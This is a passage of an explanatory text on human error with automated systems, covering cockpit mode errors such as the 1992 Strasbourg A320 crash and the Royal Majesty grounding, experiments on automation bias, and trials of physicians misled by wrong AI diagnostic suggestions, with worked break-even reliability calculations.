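A mode error can result from any of Reason's types of error. A pilot who forgets to change modes makes a lapse, one who presses the wrong button makes a slip, and one who misunderstands what a mode does makes a mistake.

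Modes can also change by accident. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) printed a report from the captain of a DC-9 that was cruising at 34,000 feet. The first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from the mode that holds altitude to climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an altitude alert sounded when the plane was 250 feet too high, and the crew flew back down.

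### Automation surprises

The researchers David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied how airline crews lose track of their autopilots. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), they used the term "automation surprise" for when an automatic system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They concluded that the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the system works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next.

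The throttles of the Boeing 737-300 meet the first condition. During takeoff, an automatic system moves them to takeoff power. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots (nautical miles per hour), the system will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. Above that speed, they stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who abandons a takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the system as well as close the throttles.

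In one of the simulator studies behind Woods and Sarter's account, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built awkward events into the flight and asked questions along the way. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttles. Only three of them noticed the omission when the researchers asked about it directly.

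The pilots described this procedure but did not carry it out, and some argued afterwards that they could have just held the throttles back. The result may therefore overstate how many would have failed in a real takeoff. Researchers also observed how pilots responded when the radio signal that guides the final descent failed. The signal's marker disappeared from the display in front of them, and some took several minutes to notice.

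Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover. By contrast, routine checks revealed 31% of 120 errors that crews caught themselves in Alexander's incident reports, and the aircraft's behaviour revealed only 14%. But these were errors of every kind, and a routine check may catch a wrong altitude setting more easily than a misunderstood mode.

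### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The captain had planned to approach the runway from the opposite direction and then circle round to land, but changed the plan to avoid a delay. The new approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, beginning about 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the airport. Instead, the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

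A pilot could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a chosen angle, in flight path angle mode, or at a chosen rate, in vertical speed mode. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), both modes used the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "−3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "−33". The letters that identified the mode were about a third the size of the digits.

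The descent rate for a given angle depends on the speed over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

The aircraft was flying at about 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet per minute. At an angle of 3.3 degrees, it would have descended at about 990 feet per minute (17,200 × tan 3.3°). The table compares the two meanings of the digits for the drop from 5,000 feet, where the descent began, to the crash site at 2,620 feet.

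| Mode | Display | Descent rate (feet per minute) | Descent angle | Time to lose 2,380 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | 990 | 3.3° | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| Vertical speed | −33 | 3,300 | 10.9° | 43 seconds |

The wrong mode made the descent more than three times as steep. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis from a German university group, gives the normal rate as 800 feet per minute, at a slower approach speed of about 140 knots. The aircraft took time to reach its full descent rate, so the flight lasted just under a minute after the captain started the descent.

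The investigators could not prove how the wrong value came about, but they considered two explanations likely. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical nearby button that changed the altitude units. Or the captain may have meant to use vertical speed mode but dialled in the digits from the approach briefing out of habit. They judged an equipment fault very improbable.

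The layout of the controls made it easy to forget which mode was on. One button in the middle of the panel switched the steering and vertical modes together, so heading mode, which was convenient for following the controller's turn instructions, came with vertical speed mode. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to the other pair of modes before the final turn, but the captain may have put this off while the controller was still giving headings. The captain could then start the descent with the knob on the right of the panel without looking at the mode button again.

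Other instruments showed that something was wrong. The vertical speed needle went to the end of its scale and turned amber, and the airspeed rose. The captain extended the airbrakes to control the speed, apparently without asking why it was rising. Both pilots were preoccupied with their last turn, which had left them to one side of the approach path. About 15 seconds before the crash, the captain said they would have to "watch it doesn't descend", and the co-pilot went on talking about their sideways position. An automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet one second before impact. At their descent rate of 55 feet per second, they would have had less than four seconds even over flat ground.

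Investigators from the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism could not show that the layout caused the error. They noted that both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The pilots also communicated poorly and omitted required altitude calls. But the investigators also found that errors of this type were common in A320 training and still occurred in service.

Tests before the aircraft entered service had not revealed the problem. Observers recorded 81 errors on 50 test flights and 16 on 20 simulator flights, and traced none to confusion between modes. The records do not show which modes the crews used, so the tests may barely have covered this one. There were also too few flights to reliably reveal a rare error. If crews confused the modes once in every 1,000 approaches, 70 flights would have had only about a 7% chance of including a case.

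### Repeating the error with other pilots

To find out whether most pilots would have missed the signs that the Strasbourg crew missed, Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, re-created the error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve working airline pilots flew a series of approaches in simulated cloud, using flight path angle mode. The researchers told them that the study was about a head-up display, a glass screen in front of the window that shows flight information. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as the second pilot secretly selected vertical speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at 3.2 degrees.

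| What the pilot did | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed the steep descent at once and had the mode corrected | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet | 6 |
| Did not act before hitting the ground | 4 |

The six who acted late had already lost more height than the Strasbourg aircraft did before it crashed. All twelve pilots found the rising descent rate confusing and worrying, but only one worked out the cause. Some asked for speed brakes, which the Strasbourg captain had also used, or for a shallower angle. They had not noticed that the aircraft was no longer following an angle.

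The experiment is good evidence that a wrong mode is hard to detect once someone has selected it, but it does not show how often pilots select one. None of the twelve had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the cover story drew their attention away from the mode display. They also had less reason to be suspicious than a real crew, because another person operated the panel.

Real crews had made the same error and survived. Johnson and Pritchett describe an approach to London Gatwick in 1988 in which the crew intended a three-degree descent but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. A ground proximity warning alerted them, and they climbed away. In a similar case at San Diego in 1990, the crew recognized the error after about ten seconds and pulled up.

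Sometimes a crew notices at once that something is wrong and then works against the autopilot. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The co-pilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots tried to continue descending. They pushed on the controls, but the design did not let them override the autopilot that way. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

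### The Royal Majesty

The Strasbourg error lasted less than a minute, but a ship's crew can misread a machine for more than a day. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the way from Bermuda to Boston. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

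About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. This method cannot account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The NTSB found that the autopilot's software did not check for the switch to dead reckoning, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

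BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, an article on a boating website, reports that a brief alarm sounded on the bridge when the change happened, but the crew was busy leaving harbour and nobody noticed it. After that, the only sign was a small "DR" on the receiver's display. The positions looked as exact as before.

The ship left at about midday on 9 June and ran aground at about 10:25 the next evening. Wind and sea pushed it 17 miles off course over about 33½ hours, an average of only half a mile an hour, so an officer comparing two positions an hour apart would have seen nothing odd.

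Hand plotting produces a different pattern of errors. A navigator who fixes the ship's position from landmarks or stars will usually be slightly wrong each time, but the error does not carry over to the next fix. If each hourly fix is off by a mile in a random direction, the position after 33 hours is still off by about a mile, and the scatter of points on the chart shows the uncertainty. Navigators also used dead reckoning by hand, and its errors grew in the same way as the Royal Majesty's, but someone who has just worked out a position with a pencil knows that it is an estimate. When GPS is working, it is far more accurate than any of these methods, which is why crews come to rely on it.

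A check helps only if it uses a separate source of information. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* describes the master looking at the chart and at the planned track on the radar, then leaving the bridge. Both probably showed positions from the GPS receiver, in which case they would have agreed wherever the ship was. The radiotherapy clinic that switched off its treatment-room displays was trying to avoid this kind of false agreement.

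The ship did carry an independent source of position information, a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses transmitters on land (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The crew used it after the grounding to find out where they were. The appearance of the sea was another source. Shortly before the ship struck, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing.

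The same weakness may have affected other ships. The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding* reported that at least 200 other vessels used the same model of bridge system. Their crews could all have made the same error after losing a satellite signal, which would make it a common-cause error.

Satellite navigation can mislead drivers even when the position is correct. The map data may be faulty and fail to show a road closure or a low bridge, or the driver may make a selection error, such as choosing the wrong one of two towns with the same name. Newspapers report the most dramatic cases, such as cars driven into water, but like the spreadsheet "horror stories", these cannot show how common such accidents are. They leave out the trips on which the device prevented a wrong turn or let the driver watch the road instead of a paper map.

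### An order in the wrong units

The 39-fold antibiotic overdose was also a mode error. *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, describes how a doctor at the UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco entered a child's dose as 160, meaning milligrams. The doctor did not notice that the ordering system had switched to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The system multiplied the dose by the child's weight, about 39 kg, and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams. The child needed intensive care but survived.

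As at Strasbourg, the number was right but the unit was wrong. This error multiplies the intended dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, so a 5 kg baby would get five times the intended dose and an 80 kg adult 80 times. A misplaced decimal point in a handwritten order gives a tenfold error. Someone writing "160 mg" on paper also has to write the unit, and the order means the same thing to everyone who reads it.

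### Did automated cockpits change the mix of errors?

These cases show that mode errors can be catastrophic, but not that they have replaced other errors. Olson states that automation reduced wrong actions by pilots and increased failures to act when necessary. Alexander tested this idea on the 245 incident reports and found about the same mix of errors in both types of cockpit.

| Share of reported errors | Conventional aircraft | Automated aircraft |
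|---|---|---|
| Slips | 19% | 21% |
| Lapses | 45% | 39% |
| Mistakes | 36% | 40% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Failures to act made up 47% of errors on conventional aircraft and 42% on automated ones, which was not a significant difference either. Alexander found no significant difference even among errors in controlling the flight path, the main function of the automatic systems. However, the pilot who was not flying made 13% of the errors on conventional aircraft and 26% on automated ones, probably because that pilot has more chances to affect the flight path when a computer is steering.

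This is limited evidence against a complete exchange of one kind of error for another. Pilots chose what to report, and a similar mix of errors doesn't show whether the total number rose or fell. The categories of slips, lapses and mistakes are also too broad to reveal a new kind of error, because a mode error can be any of the three.

### What the remedies achieved

After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's display so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "−3300" instead of "−33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A pilot who dials in a descent can now see from the number of digits which mode is active. This should help when the pilot enters the number, but the simulator experiment suggests that a clear number is not enough later on. Both the head-up display and the main flight display showed the actual descent rate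 in four digits, yet ten of the twelve pilots reacted too late or not at all.

Ground proximity warnings have a longer record. They alert the crew to the result of a mode error without correcting the error itself. The FAA reports that in the five years before 1975, US airliners under the crew's control flew into the ground an average of 2.8 times a year. Airlines fitted the warnings between mid-1974 and the end of 1976. There were no such accidents in 1975, never more than two in a year after that, and only three in total from 1979 to 1989. Other improvements may have contributed, but the fall was large and coincided with the new equipment. Crews also reported 64 warnings to a confidential US system between 1983 and 1991, and in at least 35 cases they said the warning had prevented an accident.

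French tests from 1975 onwards produced so many false alarms that the government decided not to make the equipment compulsory, and Air Inter, which had taken part in the tests, chose not to fit it. By the end of 1991, about three quarters of the French airliners covered by the international standard had it anyway. Air Inter had started buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed it when one of them crashed near Strasbourg.

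## Checking the machine: missed alarms and wrong advice followed

An alarm changes what its users look out for. A flight crew with a ground proximity warning can wait for it to sound instead of keeping track of the plane's height above the ground, but waiting is safe only if the warning sounds whenever it should. Advice from a machine raises the same problem, because people may stop working out the answer for themselves.

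Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA by a research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, Skitka links it to both omission errors (missing what the machine did not flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). The students who proofread a letter with Word's checkers on made both kinds of error.

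People also overlook problems without a machine's help, so to count the omission errors an aid causes, researchers need a comparison group that does the same work without it.

### An aid that failed on 12 events out of 100

Skitka's group gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight flights, each just over eight minutes long, contained 100 of these events in total.

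Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers had told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate, so the students could settle any doubt by checking the right part of the screen.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average right with the aid | Average right without the aid |
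|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid's advice wrong | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised the average score by five events, but students with the aid did much worse when it failed. They missed 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while the others missed 0.18. They also followed its wrong advice on 3.92 of six occasions. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never did. (The report's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the silent events, but missing 2.44 of six leaves 59%.)

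These students did not think the aid was infallible, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even with its help, their joystick control was no better than the other group's, and they found the work just as hard. Their average score of 88.67 was barely above the 88 they would have scored by pressing whatever button the aid named and ignoring the map and gauges.

### How reliable an aid has to be

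Whether such an aid reduces errors depends on how often it is right. If r is its reliability, meaning the share of events it handles correctly, then the average number of errors it prevents per event is:

gain = r × s − (1 − r) × a

Here s is the number of errors the aid saves per event when it is right, and a is the number it adds per event when it is wrong. Both can be calculated from the averages in the table:

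s = (83.03 − 71.85) / 88 = 0.127

a = (2.44 − 0.18 + 3.92) / 12 = 0.515

Each failure therefore added about four times as many errors as each success saved. The aid breaks even when the gain is zero, which happens at:

r = a / (a + s) = 0.515 / 0.642 = 0.80

The aid was right 88% of the time. It prevented 11.18 errors and added 6.18, a net reduction of 5. An aid that was right less than 80% of the time would have made these students less accurate.

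This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error caused by the aid is instead k times as bad as an ordinary one, then at 88% reliability the aid does net harm once k exceeds 11.18/6.18, or about 1.8. The table shows how the balance would change at other reliabilities if s and a stayed the same.

| Reliability | Errors saved per 100 events | Errors added per 100 events | Net gain | Relative cost of an added error at which the gain disappears |
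|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.9 | 15.5 | −6.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 10.2 | 10.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 12.1 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 12.6 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 24 |

The break-even point also depends on how the aid fails. With the rates from the experiment, it would be 75% for an aid that failed only by staying silent and 84% for one that failed only by giving wrong advice.

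The scoring makes the aid look somewhat worse than it was. Students had to respond correctly on ordinary events, but on the silent events the researchers counted a miss only if the student did nothing, so a wrong button counted as a success. Students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow, and their total implies that they were scored as making no errors on the six wrong-advice events. Yet they got 18% of the ordinary events wrong. At that rate they would have made about 2.2 errors on the 12 failure events instead of 0.18, which would lower the number of added errors from 6.18 to 4.16 and the break-even point to 73%. Both figures are probably too low, because stricter scoring would also have found more errors among the students with the aid.

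The assumption that *a* stays the same is also doubtful. People may check a 99% reliable aid less than an 88% reliable one, and so catch fewer of its failures. A student who did only what the aid recommended would get exactly *r* of the events right, so the aid would need to be at least 84% reliable for the student to beat the unaided average. The model still suggests that a very reliable aid will usually reduce the number of errors. Whether it also reduces harm depends on how bad the remaining errors are, which can't be learned from button presses in a laboratory.

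### Looking without seeing

The students could have checked the aid in a second or two, so it is unclear why they didn't. They may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked but trusted the aid more.

To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a two-engine aircraft in which the computer reports a fire in engine 1 but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. In 18 versions of the story, the students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look for other evidence.

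In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that looking at the relevant readings is not enough to catch an aid's wrong diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to identify faults and order repairs in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Three-quarters of the students had an aid that suggested a diagnosis, which they could check by clicking on readings such as tank levels. The researchers had warned them to check. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

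Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". After a second experiment with 88 students, they concluded that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the evidence without taking it in.

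The break-even formula also applies to this experiment. The aid raised correct diagnoses from about 91% to nearly 100% when it was right, and raised wrong ones from 7% to 43% when it was wrong. That gives s = 0.09, a = 0.36 and a break-even reliability of 80%, the same as in the flying task. The match is partly luck, since the estimate of a comes from a single wrong diagnosis and a control group of 14.

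### Why checking declines

An aid lets people who are doing several things at once drop one of them. The flying students had to work the joystick constantly, so watching the gauges competed with steering for their attention. Manzey and colleagues say that people in this position withdraw attention from whatever the machine appears to be covering. This resembles the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, but an aid can cause it even when a person is busy and alert.

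Trust also grows with experience. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each correct answer makes the user trust the aid a little more and check it slightly less. Reduced checking rarely has bad consequences, because a good aid rarely fails, so the habit becomes stronger. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and its effect is much larger than that of a correct answer. In earlier experiments by the same group, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses less thoroughly.

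Checking also takes effort. In the life-support experiment, students almost always checked completely (98%) when a diagnosis required only two readings, but the figure fell to 91% for faults that also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair after one click skipped the most steps, usually the adjustments.

Some of this is reasonable. A check is worth making when its cost c is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

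c < (1 − r) × d × L

where d is the chance that the check catches an error and L is the cost of an error that gets through. Suppose that an aid is right 99% of the time and a one-minute check catches 80% of its errors. If an undetected error takes an hour to put right, the check saves about half a minute on average and isn't worth making. If the error costs ten hours, the check saves nearly five minutes. A person who has learned to skip checks on cheap errors may carry the habit over to expensive ones, since the aid looks the same in both cases.

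Beliefs about the aid also seem to matter. Skitka's students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those who thought the aid often failed made fewer errors. One sentence in the report has this reversed, but the correlations in the report are negative. The students reported these beliefs after the task, so their errors may have shaped their beliefs rather than the reverse.

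Finally, people may follow an aid because it recommends acting rather than doing nothing. In another of Skitka's imaginary cases, a nuclear plant's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Students tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, and this tendency was about as strong for the gauges as for the computer. Since the aid in the flying task usually recommended pressing a button, a preference for action may explain some of the commission errors there.

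### A second person, a prompt and some training

Skitka's group then tested several remedies on 144 students, who did a shorter version of the flying task alone or in pairs. In a pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the screen and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Some students saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Some had been told they must check every instruction, and some had also been taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

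| Remedy | Effect on omission errors | Effect on commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | None found | None found |
| "Verify" beside each instruction | None found | None found |
| Being told to check every instruction | None found | 3.31 of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training (not a clear difference) |
| Learning about both kinds of error | None found | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 |

Learning about the errors cut commission errors by about a third, but the students still followed wrong advice more than 40% of the time. If the same reduction had applied in the first experiment, the break-even reliability would have fallen only from 80% to 76%. The lesson made no difference to omissions, perhaps because people have nothing to make them suspicious when an event is unannounced. To catch it, they have to scan the gauges constantly.

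The second person's failure to catch missed events is more surprising. Across all groups, students missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If the co-pilot had watched independently and just as carefully, both would have missed an event only about 10% of the time. But the co-pilots had sums to do, and each student could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. The pairs also shared one aid, so when it failed to announce an event, neither student got an alert.

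All of these participants were students with brief training, and professionals might do better. Skitka reports that a related simulator study also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison. According to Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots on what to do when ice forms on an aircraft. Aids improved their decisions when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. This supports Wiener and Curry's concern about computers that name a single best option, although the three kinds of aid in the life-support experiment led to similar numbers of wrong diagnoses.

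### Physicians and wrong answers from ChatGPT

A cockpit aid usually monitors a few known conditions. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025 to study what happens when such answers are wrong.

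The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The others received suggestions without these errors.

| Measure | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
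|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The main difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the errors affected only those physicians, their loss would have been about 40 points per flawed case.

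Part of this effect comes from the scoring. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, states that physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence supporting or opposing each one, and for sensible next steps. One wrong diagnosis could therefore lower a physician's score in several places. But the score for the top diagnosis fell by even more, so counting one error repeatedly does not fully explain the effect.

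The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians from flawed advice, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because both groups had ChatGPT. In terms of the break-even model, the trial measured s + a, the gap between good and bad advice. To find the break-even reliability, researchers would also need to know how the physicians would have scored alone. AI could only hurt them if they would have scored as well as the group with good advice, whereas even frequent errors would have done no harm if they would have scored as badly as the group with flawed advice.

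*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two trials that did include physicians without AI. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnoses whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But physicians and AI together were not clearly better than AI alone, much as Skitka's students had barely outscored their aid.

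Another objection is that the drop in scores may have little to do with machines. A physician given a wrong diagnosis by a respected colleague or a textbook would probably do worse too. To show a bias towards automation in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same wrong suggestions from a human source. This is a strong objection to the trial's title, and it fits Skitka's finding that students who knew the reliability of both sources showed no preference for the computer.

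This objection is weaker against the broader idea of automation bias. The students who missed unannounced events had received no advice about them, so bad advice cannot explain what they missed. For patients, it also matters little whether a physician would have believed a colleague just as readily. A colleague's wrong opinion usually affects the few patients they discuss, whereas many hospitals can consult the same AI model, so one flaw in it could cause the same error at many of them.

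### Answering first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before seeing its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the response of CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could then change the answer.

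Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Based on the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about as reliable as the aid in the flying task.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 | 577 | +104 |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 | −17 |
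| All | 736 | 521 | 608 | +87 |

Here s is 104/644, or 0.16, and a is 17/92, or 0.18, so the break-even reliability is about 53%, compared with 80% for the students. An error caused by CORA would have had to be about six times as harmful as an ordinary one to cancel the gain. The difference may be partly because the physicians answered first and so had their own answer to compare with CORA's. But they also started with a lower score than the students, which left more room for improvement, and the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first. Some physicians might also have corrected an answer on a second look without help.

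The physicians relied on CORA too little more often than too much. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they kept their own wrong answer 61 times out of 171. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong advice 17 times out of 48. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right 87.5% of the time, five points more often than they were. The therapists in Edinburgh who dismissed a correct warning of a double dose made the same kind of error. Remedies that simply make people more suspicious could therefore increase errors.

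A better remedy would help people tell good advice from bad, and citations seem a natural way to do that. Physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported each answer. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 66% of the others. But when CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they did not. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

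Explanations have a similarly mixed record. The review in *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the AI showed a visual explanation. General warnings, which appear beside every answer and so don't show which one is wrong, seem to do less. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the disclaimer did not work, much like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment.

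The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions, with AI answers in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most. A differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. One plausible reason is that radiologists can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, while a list of conditions looks thorough but gives them less to check.

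## Does total harm fall?

Skitka's students made fewer errors with an aid than without one, but the aid would have done net harm if each error it added had been more than 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. The experiment could not show how bad the added errors were, because a student's wrong button press hurts no one. Accident and hospital records do show injuries, but they make it hard to isolate a tool's effect because people who have the tool often do different work from people who don't.

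### What a fair comparison needs

To tell whether a tool reduces total harm, researchers need the people with it and the people without it to do the same tasks. The surest way to ensure this is to assign the tool at random. When that isn't possible, they can compare similar users, such as pilots of the same model of aircraft.

The comparison also needs a common denominator that reflects how often something could go wrong. Airliner accidents happen mostly around takeoff and landing, so manufacturers count accidents per flight. A rate per hour would make long-haul aircraft look safer because they land less often.

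A comparison of total harm has to count the severity of errors as well as their number, as with nurses A and B. Errors also have to be equally likely to be discovered in both groups.

### Light aircraft with digital cockpits

Pilots of light aircraft traditionally read their speed, height and attitude from separate round dials. Around 2002, manufacturers began replacing the dials with computer screens, in what is called a digital or "glass" cockpit. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light aircraft had one. Manufacturers had nearly completed the change before anyone had enough accident data to judge its effect on safety.

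The US National Transportation Safety Board compared 8,364 single-engine aircraft of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006. The table gives figures from *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, a flight instructor's account of the board's March 2010 meeting, and rates per aircraft calculated from those figures.

| Measure | Digital cockpit | Conventional cockpit |
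|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 23 | 50 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The digital aircraft had fewer accidents but a higher fatal accident rate per hour, which looks like Wiener's "fewer, but more critical errors". Per aircraft, however, the digital group had slightly fewer fatal accidents. The hourly rate is the better measure here, because the conventional aircraft flew more hours a year and tended to be older, so they had more time in which an accident could happen.

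But the two groups of aircraft were also used differently. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the US aviation regulator, flying schools used the conventional aircraft more. Students make many bad landings, but usually at speeds low enough to survive. The digital aircraft made longer trips and flew more in cloud. Among flights that ended in accidents, the average trip was 96 miles for digital aircraft and 25 for conventional ones. The pilots' association AOPA responded in *NTSB studies glass cockpits and safety* that "the key is the mission". When a board member asked whether the aircraft or the mission explained the difference, a staff member could not say for sure.

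The flight instructor used national figures to estimate a fatal accident rate of 0.46 per 100,000 hours for instruction and 1.70 for personal and business flying. That gap is wider than the one between digital and conventional aircraft, so a difference in use could explain the whole result, but only if it were extreme. If these were the only two kinds of flying and the digital aircraft did no instruction, the conventional ones would have needed to spend about 80% of their hours on it. Cloud and darkness could account for some of what the difference in use doesn't explain.

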